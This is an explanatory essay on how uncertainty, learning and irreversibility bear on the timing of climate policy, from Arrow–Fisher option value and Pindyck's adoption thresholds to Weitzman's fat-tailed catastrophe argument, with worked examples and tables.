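# Irreversibility and the timing of climate policy: whether uncertainty favours cutting emissions now or waiting

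## What are the two irreversibilities, and when does the prospect of learning favour earlier cuts?

Greenhouse gases are stock pollutants, which means the harm they do depends on how much has built up in the atmosphere, not only on each year's emissions. Some stay there for centuries. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of all carbon dioxide emitted will remain for several thousand years. Environmental irreversibility means that the accumulated gas, or the damage it does, will not go away quickly, and some of it may never do so. Policy irreversibility means that much of the cost of abatement, the reduction of emissions below what they would otherwise be, is sunk and cannot be recovered. For example, a utility that has scrapped its coal plants and built gas ones cannot get back the money it spent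 if warming proves harmless.

Uncertainty about how much damage warming will do is not in itself a reason to wait. A government that expects to know no more in twenty years than it knows today gains nothing by putting off its decision. The case for waiting depends on learning, which means getting information about damages or costs before a later decision. When a decision-maker expects to learn, keeping a choice open has extra value, called option value.

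*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) used this idea to argue for preserving what nobody can restore, as did Claude Henry in the same year. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) sets out the argument as a decision tree. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that developing a valley brings 1 now and 4 later and is permanent, while preserving it is equally likely to be worth 8 or nothing. An owner who will learn nothing more develops the valley, because development is worth 5 and preservation an expected 4. An owner who will learn the value of preservation before a second decision preserves the valley for now. She will then keep preserving it if the value is 8 and develop it for 4 if the value is nothing, which is worth 6 on average. Learning therefore adds 2 to the value of preserving now but nothing to the value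 of developing now, because a developed valley leaves no later decision for the information to improve. The irreversibility effect is the general claim that the prospect of learning should make a decision-maker commit less to an irreversible action today.

Applied to the climate, this argument can favour either cutting emissions early or waiting, as Kolstad (1996) pointed out in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, although a number of economists read it as a case for early cuts. A society that expects to learn may want to emit less today, in case the gas proves harmful. It may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the gas proves harmless and the equipment is wasted. It cannot do both, because cutting emissions requires the equipment. In Kolstad's two-period theory, the net direction depends on how fast the gas decays, how fast the capital wears out and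 how much damage society expects. Slower decay makes the mistake of over-emitting last longer, and slower depreciation does the same for over-investing.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, puts the same conflict in terms of the standard cost-benefit rule, which adopts a policy if the present value of its expected benefits exceeds that of its expected costs. The rule ignores the option to delay. Sunk costs therefore bias it towards adopting a policy too soon, and lasting damage biases it towards adopting one too late. (Pindyck's own models try to put a figure on the balance.)

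### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Does irreversibility favour early cuts?" can refer to two different comparisons. The first holds learning fixed and compares a world where nobody can remove gas from the air with one where somebody can. The second holds the physics fixed and compares a society that expects to learn with one that does not. The two comparisons lead to the same conclusion in the valley case but often to different conclusions for a stock pollutant, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them.

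The inability to remove greenhouse gas matters only if society may later want to remove it. Suppose the worst possible news about damages would lead the world to cut its emissions by two thirds. It could do that whether or not it can push emissions below zero, so the limit at zero gives no reason for extra caution today. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, traces this point to Kolstad and to the economists Alistair and David Ulph.

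A two-period example illustrates these points. Emissions e₁ and e₂ each bring a benefit of e − e²/2, so without damage the best level would be 1 in each period. At the end, the accumulated gas does damage of d(e₁ + e₂)²/2, where d is equally likely to be 0 or 4. There is no discounting, no decay and no abatement capital.

A society that will not learn d before period 2 uses its average, 2, and emits 0.20 in each period. Because it plans to emit something in period 2, its choice is the same whether or not negative emissions are possible. A society that will learn d and can go below zero emits 0.43 in period 1, then emits 1 in period 2 if the news is good or removes 0.14 if the news is bad. If removal is impossible, this society emits only 0.33 in period 1, because it could not reverse any of those emissions after bad news. So irreversibility lowers early emissions from 0.43 to 0.33 when society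 will learn d, while learning raises them from 0.20 to 0.33 when removal is impossible.

The reason is that learning lowers the expected harm from one more unit of early emissions, because society can emit less later if emissions prove harmful. At e₁ = 0.20, the expected harm without learning is 0.80. With learning, society will cut its later emissions almost to nothing if d is 4, so the extra unit adds to a smaller stock and does harm of 0.96. If d is 0, the extra unit does no harm, so the average is 0.48.

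With different numbers, learning lowers early emissions. Now d is 1 or 3, which leaves the average at 2, and the benefit in period 2 is 0.6e₂ − e₂²/2, so society has less use for emissions later. Emissions cannot be negative. The best e₁ is 0.33 without learning and 0.31 with it. A society that does not learn already plans to emit nothing in period 2, so it could not emit any less if it learned that d is 3. If it learns that d is 1, it emits in period 2 after all, and the extra gas makes each early unit more harmful than it would be if period 2 emissions stayed at zero.

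| Best emissions in period 1 | No learning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| d is 0 or 4; negative emissions possible | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| d is 0 or 4; negative emissions impossible | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| d is 1 or 3, lower later benefit; negative emissions possible | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| d is 1 or 3, lower later benefit; negative emissions impossible | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Early emissions fall or stay the same as you move down the table from "possible" to "impossible". They rise as you move across from no learning to learning in every row except the one where the limit at zero binds even on average expectations, which is three rows out of four.

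### Epstein's conditions and the simplest warming model

Larry Epstein had shown in 1980 that the results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry rested on special cases. His theorem concerns a function J(x₁, π), the best expected payoff a decision-maker can get in period 2 after choosing x₁ in period 1 and coming to hold the probabilities π. The slope of J with respect to x₁ measures how a little more x₁ today changes that future payoff. As Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) restate the result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, better information leads to no more x₁ if this slope is a concave function of π, and to no less if it is convex. Better information spreads beliefs out around the same average, since some news makes high damage more likely and other news makes it less likely. Spreading out the argument of a concave function lowers its average value, so the expected future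 return to x₁ falls, which is a reason to choose less of it.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition. The example above shows why. Let m be the value of d that society expects after the news. While society still emits in period 2, the harm from an extra early unit is m(1 + e₁)/(1 + m). This harm rises more and more slowly as m grows, because society responds to worse news by cutting later emissions. Once those emissions reach zero, society can cut no further, and the harm becomes m × e₁, a straight and steeper line. With e₁ at one third, the slope quadruples at m = 3. The whole curve is therefore neither concave nor convex, so Epstein's theorem does not settle the question.

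Ulph and Ulph therefore derived their own sufficient condition. As Fisher and Narain (2002) describe it in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, the irreversibility effect holds if the limit at zero already binds without learning. The last row of the table meets this condition, but the second row does not.

The Ulphs' condition is demanding because society would have to plan, on present knowledge, for zero emissions later and wish it could go lower. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, thought it "rather unlikely" that anyone would come to want negative emissions. They saw the real danger of emitting too much now as the need for very steep cuts later. A government with a net-zero target is closer to meeting the condition than any government was in the 1990s, though aiming for zero is still different from wanting to go below it.

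Removal may also be expensive rather than impossible. Mäler studied a case in which society can restore a resource at a fixed price per unit, and concluded that there is no general irreversibility effect, since better information can raise or lower early use. He suggested that this may be why serious scholars had reached opposite conclusions about greenhouse gases. The intuition carries over to carbon removal. A fixed price for removing a tonne caps what an extra tonne emitted today can cost, so the possibility of very bad news becomes a weaker reason for early caution.

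### How much learning matters in the simulations

Theory does not settle whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower current abatement, so several economists estimated the effect numerically. In the working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to David Maddison's empirical model of warming. They found that, for most parameter values, current abatement should be lower with learning than without it. Narain and Fisher note that the sufficient condition from the two-period theory no longer held once the Ulphs extended the model to many periods.

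Kolstad's other paper of 1996, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, used a stochastic growth model with both irreversibilities, in which the damage from warming is uncertain. Sunk abatement capital reduced early investment slightly. The irreversibility of greenhouse gas accumulation had no significant effect. Kolstad also found that a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one because it keeps policy more flexible.

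Only the capital mattered because the limit at zero never bound in his simulation. However bad the news, damages were never severe enough for society to want to stop emitting altogether, whereas an owner of sunk equipment can regret it after ordinary good news. Webster reports a second explanation, which Kolstad and William Nordhaus both gave. The existing stock decays so slowly that the emissions of the next few years change the total very little. The slow decay that makes the pollution irreversible also makes any one decade's emissions a small part of the problem.

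Webster's more general point is that learning can affect today's decision only if today's action changes the marginal cost or marginal damage that a later decision-maker will face. If ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0, where C₂ is total costs in period 2, the best first step is the same with or without learning. Early emissions may still do a lot of harm in that case, but they do not change what the later decision-maker should do. In the small example above, the interaction is strong because e₁ makes up a large share of the final stock. In the integrated model that Webster ran at MIT, the interaction was minimal, and the best emissions limit for today was the same whether or not the uncertainty would be resolved.

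These results are weaker evidence than they look that learning does not matter. Webster argued that most climate-economy models leave out interactions that could be important, such as induced technical change, where abatement today makes abatement cheaper tomorrow. In a simple example with a stronger interaction of this kind, learning did affect the first step. The simulations also disagree on the sign of the effect, with learning leading to more early abatement in Nordhaus's 1994 model and less in the Ulphs'. A small change in assumptions can reverse the sign of an effect this close to zero.

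### Attitudes to risk

Gollier and colleagues looked for an answer in people's preferences, independently of any limit on emissions. In their model, people consume c₁ in period 1 and c₂ in period 2, and a share δ of c₁ remains toxic in period 2. Utility in period 2 is v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)), where x is the unknown harm per unit. People learn something about x from scientific research between the two periods.

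The prospect of better science affects consumption now in two ways. Better science will let people fit their later exposure to the facts, which is an argument for waiting. But people will expose themselves more after good news, which makes their future more variable as seen from today, and some people respond to that by consuming less now. Economists call this disposition prudence and measure it by −v‴/v″, just as they measure risk aversion by −v″/v′. Gollier and colleagues showed that better information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. The result was basically the same with or without an irreversibility constraint.

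For the utility function that economists use most, in which relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and absolute risk aversion is γ/c. The condition then becomes γ < 1, which is a fairly mild aversion to risk. Above 1, the prospect of better science favours more consumption today. A higher γ strengthens the motive for precaution, but it also raises the value of adjusting to the news, and above 1 the second effect is larger. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

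Narain and colleagues objected that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect, so the effect may hold in many cases that fail them. Part of the dispute arises because Gollier and colleagues asked when every improvement in information lowers early consumption. A particular improvement may lower it even where the general condition fails, as in the last row of the table, where Epstein's theorem is inconclusive but learning still lowers emissions. In a later article, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argued that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. They accepted, however, that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With the usual utility function, that unwillingness means a high γ, so the two camps nearly agree on this point.

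### Which irreversibility weighs more

Narain and Fisher thought that earlier simulations had understated the effect of the gas's irreversibility, partly because of how they defined irreversibility. Kolstad and the Ulphs equated it with the constraint that emissions cannot be negative. Narain and Fisher call the stock of gas irreversible if it neither decays naturally nor responds to abatement, which brings the decay rate into the definition. They also let emissions affect the probability of a catastrophe, which earlier authors had treated as given. In their many-period model, the irreversibility of the gas had a stronger effect on early policy than that of the capital.

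Five years later, the same two economists reached the opposite ranking. Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, used a two-period model and found that sunk capital had a stronger effect than either the persistence of greenhouse gas or the risk that grows as the gas accumulates. This reversal may be partly because the model has only one later period in which the gas can do harm.

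Fisher and Narain point out that the sign of the result also depends on how sunk capital is defined. Kolstad treated capital as more sunk the longer it lasts, whereas they treat it as more sunk the harder it is to convert into consumption or other equipment. Early investment rises when equipment lasts longer, because it is then a better investment, and falls when equipment can't be converted to another use, because it is then a worse one.

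Both of their papers mainly vary the degree of irreversibility, not how much society will learn, so they do not contradict the Ulphs' finding that learning tends to raise early emissions. The papers agree that early investment in abatement should be higher if greenhouse gas persists, lower if capital cannot be converted to other uses, and higher if the risk of disaster rises with the stock of gas. They differ only in how they rank these effects.

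## How much is it worth to wait before adopting a costly policy?

Kolstad and the Ulphs modelled how much a society should emit or invest in each period. Robert Pindyck asked when a society should adopt a policy whose cost it cannot recover. The standard cost-benefit rule ignores the option to delay, so a policy can satisfy the rule and still be worth putting off.

### A decision that can wait ten years

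Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, illustrated this with a small example. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, all of which joins the stock. The stock decays by 2 per cent a year, and each ton in it does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal probability. A policy that permanently ends the emissions has a sunk cost of $2 billion. The discount rate is 4 per cent.

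A ton emitted today does harm over its lifetime with a present value of 20/(0.04 + 0.02), or $333. Emitting 300,000 tons every year forever does harm with a present value of $2.5 billion. The policy brings a net gain of $0.5 billion, so under the standard rule it is worth adopting.

Now suppose the government waits ten years and then adopts the policy only if damage has risen to $30. (The break-even level at that point is $16, so at $10 the policy would not be worth its cost.) Let K be the cost of the policy, E₀ yearly emissions, r the discount rate, δ the decay rate, T the delay, θ₀ today's damage per ton and θ_L the low future value. The cost of acting now rather than waiting is

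F_C = K(1 − ½e^(−rT))

This is $2 billion less the present value of an even chance of spending $2 billion in ten years, which comes to $1.330 billion. The benefit of acting now is

F_B = E₀θ₀(1 − e^(−rT)) / [r(r + δ)] + E₀θ_L e^(−rT) / [2r(r + δ)]

The first term, $0.824 billion, is the expected harm from ten more years of emissions. The second, $0.419 billion, is the expected harm from emissions after year ten if damage turns out low and the government never adopts the policy. They total $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

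| Decay rate | Future damage per ton | Cost of acting now ($bn) | Benefit of acting now ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| 0.5% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.658 | Act now, by 0.328 |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |
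| 0.5% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 1.099 | Wait, by 0.231 |

Pindyck noted that a decay rate of 2 per cent is high for greenhouse gases and that a consensus estimate would be closer to 0.5 per cent. He did not run the example at that rate, but his formulas give the two rows in the table. With damage of $10 or $30, the slower decay turns a narrow case for waiting into a clear case for acting now. With damage of $0 or $40, waiting is better at all three rates.

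The high-damage value appears in neither formula because, if damage turns out high, the government ends up with the policy whether it acted at once or waited, and the two plans differ only in the first ten years. If damage turns out low, a government that acted at once regrets having spent $2 billion. Waiting is valuable because it avoids that regret, which is greater when low damage means $0 instead of $10. Pindyck called this a "good news principle", since low damage is good news for society but bad news for anyone who has already paid for the equipment.

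The bad outcome still matters to a government's decision, but it does so through average damage, which the standard rule already takes into account. Pindyck held that average at $20 while he widened the range. If instead the high value rises from $30 to $50 and the low value stays at $10, the average and today's damage both rise to $30, and acting now is worth about $0.33 billion more than waiting.

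Making the policy in the example partly reversible also favours acting now. If the government could cancel it in year ten and recover 90 per cent of the cost, acting now would be worth $0.098 billion more than waiting, even at 2 per cent decay. If it could recover less than 62.5 per cent, the option to cancel would make no difference, because the renewed emissions would do more harm than the recovered money was worth.

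The policy could also cut emissions only partially, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. Waiting is then better by $68 million if permanently eliminating the first ton of yearly emissions costs $4,000, but acting now is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for the cheapest measures and for those that a later government can undo.

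### The adoption threshold

In the two-period example, all the news arrives on one date. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, a paper published in 2000, assumed instead that news about damage arrives continually and that the government can act at any time. Damage per ton, θ, follows a geometric Brownian motion, which means that it moves by random percentages from its current level. The government should adopt the policy as soon as θ reaches the adoption threshold

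θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × K(r − α)(r + δ − α)/(βE₀)

where

γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here α is the expected yearly growth of damage per ton, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change) and β is the share of emissions that joins the stock, which Pindyck sets to 1. The other symbols are as before. The second part of the formula is the level of damage that justifies adopting the policy under the standard rule. The first part, γ/(γ − 1), is a multiplier that is greater than 1 and grows with volatility.

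With the numbers from the earlier example and no expected growth in damage, the standard rule is to adopt the policy once damage reaches $16. If volatility is 0.2, γ is 2, so the multiplier is 2 and the threshold rises to $32. If volatility is 0.4, the threshold is about $60. When damage is $20 and volatility is 0.2, the option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion. Adopting it immediately would give up that option for a net benefit of $0.5 billion.

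Pindyck used these results to argue that economists had paid too much attention to the discount rate. Increasing the rate from 4 to 6 per cent raises the threshold from $32 to about $57, roughly the same effect as doubling the volatility. But the plausible range is much wider for volatility than for the discount rate, and most cost-benefit studies in effect set volatility to zero.

The threshold is also sensitive to two numbers that matter a good deal for the climate, the decay rate and the expected growth of damage. The formula gives these values:

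| Decay rate | Expected growth of damage | Standard rule | Volatility 0.2 | Volatility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | $16 | $32 | $60 |
| 0.5% | 0 | $12 | $24 | $45 |
| 2% | 1% a year | $10 | $25 | $47 |
| 0.5% | 1% a year | $7 | $17 | $33 |

With damage at $20 today, the government would adopt the policy in every row under the standard rule. If it counts the value of waiting, it should act now only in the last row, and only at the lower volatility. A decay rate of 0.5 per cent was enough to reverse the two-period result with damage of $10 or $30, but it is not enough here. One reason is that there is more to learn. With a volatility of 0.2, the standard deviation of damage after ten years is about 70 per cent of its average, compared with 50 per cent in the two-period example, and new information keeps arriving after that.

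The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Pindyck chose 0.2 because it implies a standard deviation of 200 per cent over a century, which he thought consistent with the uncertainty about the cost of warming. But waiting is worthwhile only if the government will learn more about the damage, so a government that expects its best estimate of that damage to change slowly should use a low σ, even if it is very unsure today.

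Pindyck also solved a version in which the government can tighten its limit on emissions gradually instead of adopting an all-or-nothing policy, and the same multiplier applies to each further cut. In his simulation, a government that faced no uncertainty immediately cut emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000. Greater volatility made the first cut smaller.

### Errors in the formulas

In 2011 the journal that published Pindyck's 2000 paper carried two corrections. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* (Framstad, 2011) showed that the solution was wrong when damage rises with the square of the stock. It also fully proved the solution for the linear case, which is the formula above, so the figures in the first row of the threshold table stand. *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck, 2011) found a subtle error in the derivations of both the 2000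 and 2002 papers and replaced the faulty solutions with numerical ones. A doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Environmental and Computational Economics* (2008), had already reported that the affected problems have no closed-form solution.

The source of the problem is visible in the 1998 draft, where Pindyck wrote the value of the option to adopt as Aθ^γ and treated A as a constant. A is constant in the linear case, but in the quadratic case his solution for A contains the stock of pollution, M, which changes while the government waits. The equation he was solving should therefore have included an extra term for that change.

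If there is no uncertainty, the gas does not decay and damage per ton does not grow, the correct threshold is r²K/(2E₀M). The draft's formula has M + E₀/r in place of M. With emissions of 300,000 tons a year and a discount rate of 4 per cent, E₀/r is 7.5 million tons. The correct threshold is then 75 per cent higher than the draft's when the stock is 10 million tons, 15 per cent higher at 50 million and 5 per cent higher at 150 million. The error matters most when the stock is small compared with yearly emissions, and in this case correcting it strengthens the argument for waiting.

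Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, had found a different problem, in how Pindyck treated uncertainty about the stock itself. Pindyck concluded that the more randomly the stock fluctuates, the larger it should be before a government acts. But his equation allowed the stock to become negative. Once Saphores ruled that out, the stock that justifies action fell from 25.75 to 18.5 million tons in the most variable case he compared, where yearly shocks are about 4 million tons and emissions add only 0.3 million tons a year. At low variability the two methods agreed, so the correction matters little for carbon dioxide. Saphores also found, and this may matter more, that the government should act immediately if the fluctuations grow with the stock and are large enough.

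More uncertainty about damage can also bring adoption forward. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023), the government does not know whether damage per ton is trending up or down, and it learns by observing the damage. More volatility around the trend delays adoption, as in Pindyck's model, but a steeper trend of unknown direction makes the government act earlier on average, partly because it also raises expected damage. If damage is equally likely to grow or shrink at a given percentage rate, its average rises over time, because exponential growth adds more than exponential decline takes away.

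### Whether the model gives both irreversibilities their due

Pommeret and Prieur (2009) made a more basic objection in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. They argued that environmental irreversibility creates no option value in Pindyck's model, so only the sunk cost of the policy affects the value of waiting. The threshold formula supports this. The decay rate appears only in the part that comes from the standard rule, where slower decay means more harm per ton. The multiplier depends on the volatility, the growth rate and the discount rate, but not on how long the gas lasts. This is because emissions in the model stay at a fixed level until the government adopts the policy, so it cannot emit a little less beforehand in case the damage turns out to be worse than expected.

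Pommeret and Prieur built a model that includes this choice. Society decides at every moment how much to emit but cannot emit less than zero. Damage rises with the square of the stock. Society can also pay once to bring the stock down to the level it wants, at a fixed price per ton. If that price is low, society pollutes more than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities, because it can clean up later. If the price is high, it pollutes less. The two effects cancel out at a price of about 10. The calibrated price was 27.28, the carbon tax recommended for 2005 in Nordhaus's DICE model. At that price, a society that ignores both irreversibilities pollutes too much, which is the opposite of what earlier studies concluded.

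The reversal applies only to how much to pollute before the policy is in place. The threshold for adopting the policy still rises with uncertainty, as it does in Pindyck's model. Their policy removes gas that has already accumulated, whereas Pindyck's only stops new emissions. A tax on emissions may be a poor guide to the price of removal, but a higher price would strengthen their result.

In his 2006 survey essay, Pindyck wrote that the net effect of the two irreversibilities "tends to be model-specific", but he gave a reason why his own models favour waiting. Adopting a policy permanently commits society to a different path of emissions at a large sunk cost, whereas waiting another year adds only one year's emissions. This argument is sound when a year's delay leaves the later choice unchanged.

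### Whether the assumptions still describe climate policy

A country that waits goes on building power stations, and a coal plant is as much a sunk investment as a wind farm. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2018), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, cite an estimate that the world was then planning to spend almost $1 trillion on new fossil-fuel plants, most of them coal. They show that if nobody can convert such plants to another use, society should stop building them and move to clean energy earlier than it otherwise would. In their simulations this happened only when the climate target was strict, such as a limit of 2°C. The investors in their model know the future, so the result comes from avoiding a foreseeable loss and not from the value of information.

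In Pindyck's two-period example with 2 per cent decay, waiting was better than acting now by $0.087 billion. Suppose that waiting leads utilities to build fossil-fuel plants that they must write off if the government adopts the policy in year ten. Acting now is then better if the write-off exceeds about $0.26 billion, or 13 per cent of the policy's cost.

The cost of clean energy has also changed since 2006, when Pindyck described the cost gap between fossil fuels and the alternatives as still very large. In 2018 Baldwin and colleagues reported that renewable electricity had become more competitive and was expanding dramatically. The adoption threshold is proportional to the policy's cost, K, so halving K halves the threshold, from $32 to $16 in the main example. Damage of $20 would then be above the threshold, and the government should act at once.

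Further falls in cost can favour either choice, depending on what causes them. If clean technology gets cheaper with time alone, a government gains by waiting. In the two-period example with 0.5 per cent decay, where acting now wins by $0.33 billion, waiting would win if the cost of the policy fell by more than about a third in ten years. But if costs fall because firms build more of the technology and get better at it, which economists call learning by doing, a country that waits for others to bring the cost down may find that nobody has done so. Baldwin and colleagues found early investment in renewables crucial, both for this reason and to avoid stranding fossil-fuel plants later. They acknowledged that some earlier studies had found that learning by doing has an ambiguous effect on the timing of abatement.

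Carbon removal favours waiting. Pindyck mentioned the possibility in 2006 but thought negative emissions "hard to imagine" in practice. Suppose that the gas can be removed from the air from year ten of his example, and that the government does so only if damage turns out high. At 0.5 per cent decay, waiting is better if removing a ton costs less than about half of the remaining harm it would otherwise do. The technology would also have to work on a very large scale, since 2.9 million of the 3 million tons emitted during the delay would still be in the air.

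## Does the risk of catastrophe settle the question?

In Pindyck's two-period example, the bad news is that a ton of pollutant does $30 or $40 of damage a year instead of $20. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the bad news about warming could be far worse, and that this possibility could dominate the analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that the expected value of insuring the future has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one.

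### How likely is extreme warming?

The argument starts from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists have to infer it from limited data. Weitzman averaged 22 studies cited in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The average implied a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C and roughly a 1 per cent chance that it exceeds 10°C.

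Weitzman then allowed for the carbon that warming itself releases, for example from thawing soils. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and g is their combined strength. One study suggested that the released carbon adds 0.067 to g, which raises a sensitivity of 3°C to 3.6°C but one of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman settled on a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming over two centuries or so, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

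In 2011 the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy* published an exchange between Weitzman, Pindyck and William Nordhaus. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) argued that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. An earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), also challenged the probabilities. Averaging the upper limits of several studies overstates the risk if the studies are at least partly independent, because combining independent evidence narrows the range. In Nordhaus's example, averaging the limits from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives an upper limit of 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02.

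Nordhaus also suggested ruling out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, temperature rises by about 10.8°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, after a correction for the stronger warming near the poles. This figure overstates climate sensitivity because warming also releases carbon dioxide. But the ice cores record climates much colder than the ones Weitzman feared. Weitzman had also argued that a ceiling on temperature would not help much, because nobody knows how much damage such high temperatures would do.

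### Why an unknown spread gives an infinite answer

Let C be future consumption relative to today's, after climate damage, and let y be its logarithm. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηy), where η is relative risk aversion. This value grows without limit as consumption nears zero. The amount that people today should give up for one certain extra unit in the future is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

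where β is the discount factor for time and f(y) is the probability density of y. If y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite:

E[M] = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

In practice nobody knows s. An analyst who estimates it from n observations has to average over all the values it might have, including large ones. The normal distribution then becomes a Student-t distribution:

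f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nν)]^(−(n+k)/2)

Here ν is the sample variance and k reflects prior knowledge. The two distributions are similar in the middle, but the Student-t has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. As y falls, f(y) shrinks only like a power of y, while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so E[M] is infinite however large n is.

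The table shows e^(−ηy) f(y), the contribution of each outcome to the total, when η is 2, μ is 0 and both distributions have a scale of 1. The Student-t has 10 degrees of freedom, and would have more with more observations.

| y | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| −10 | 0.00000000000004 | 350 |
| −20 | practically 0 | 120 million |

Nordhaus replied that most of what scientists know about climate sensitivity comes from physics rather than sampling, and that slightly different statistical assumptions would give a thin tail. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) argued that a policy-maker who gives each view a 50 per cent chance should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe is a worse mistake than wrongly insuring against one. He did not claim that thin-tailed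 models were wrong.

### How bad can the worst case be?

The infinite answer also depends on assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Nordhaus pointed out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. Weitzman did not defend that implication, and in his 2009 paper he put a floor under consumption, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. His "dismal theorem" states that E[M], the amount of present consumption society would give up for one more certain unit in the future, grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

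Let λ be the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. For individuals, the value of a statistical life is roughly 100 times yearly consumption per head, and Weitzman thought that the figure for civilisation could be much higher. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of destruction is

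w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

If the probability is 0.5 per cent, w before discounting is 33 per cent when λ is 100, 83 per cent when λ is 1,000 (Weitzman's own example) and 98 per cent when λ is 10,000. The floor makes the answer finite, but the choice of floor largely determines it.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the draft of his contribution to the exchange, compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7 per cent under the thin-tailed one and 4.1 per cent under the fat-tailed one. Warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T), and η is again 2. Pindyck then assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once consumption has fallen to a certain level. His formulas give these expected values:

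| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, the case for abatement is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution, because it puts more probability on moderate warming. Pindyck concluded that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin is, by itself, of little use to a government. But his examples stop the rise at warming of about 5 to 15°C, where 6 to 17 per cent of consumption is left. Weitzman's floors correspond to the rows for 1 and 0.1 per cent, where the fat tail matters a great deal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether losing 99 per cent of consumption is much worse for society than losing 90 per cent.

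In his 2011 reply, Weitzman called infinity a "side show". He was more concerned that the results depend so heavily on choices like this one, which no evidence can settle. He was equally critical of the usual assumptions about damage. A standard version of Nordhaus's DICE model puts the loss from 10°C of warming at 19 per cent of output, though Weitzman noted that the formula was never meant for such temperatures. With that loss, two centuries of 2 per cent annual growth would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman agreed with Pindyck that a fat tail for temperature matters little unless extreme warming also does extreme damage.

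If the probability that consumption falls below c shrinks like c^a for small c, E[M] is infinite only if η is at least a. Nordhaus estimated a from past economic disasters, using ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15 per cent and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Taking 3 as a typical value, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which he thought too high.

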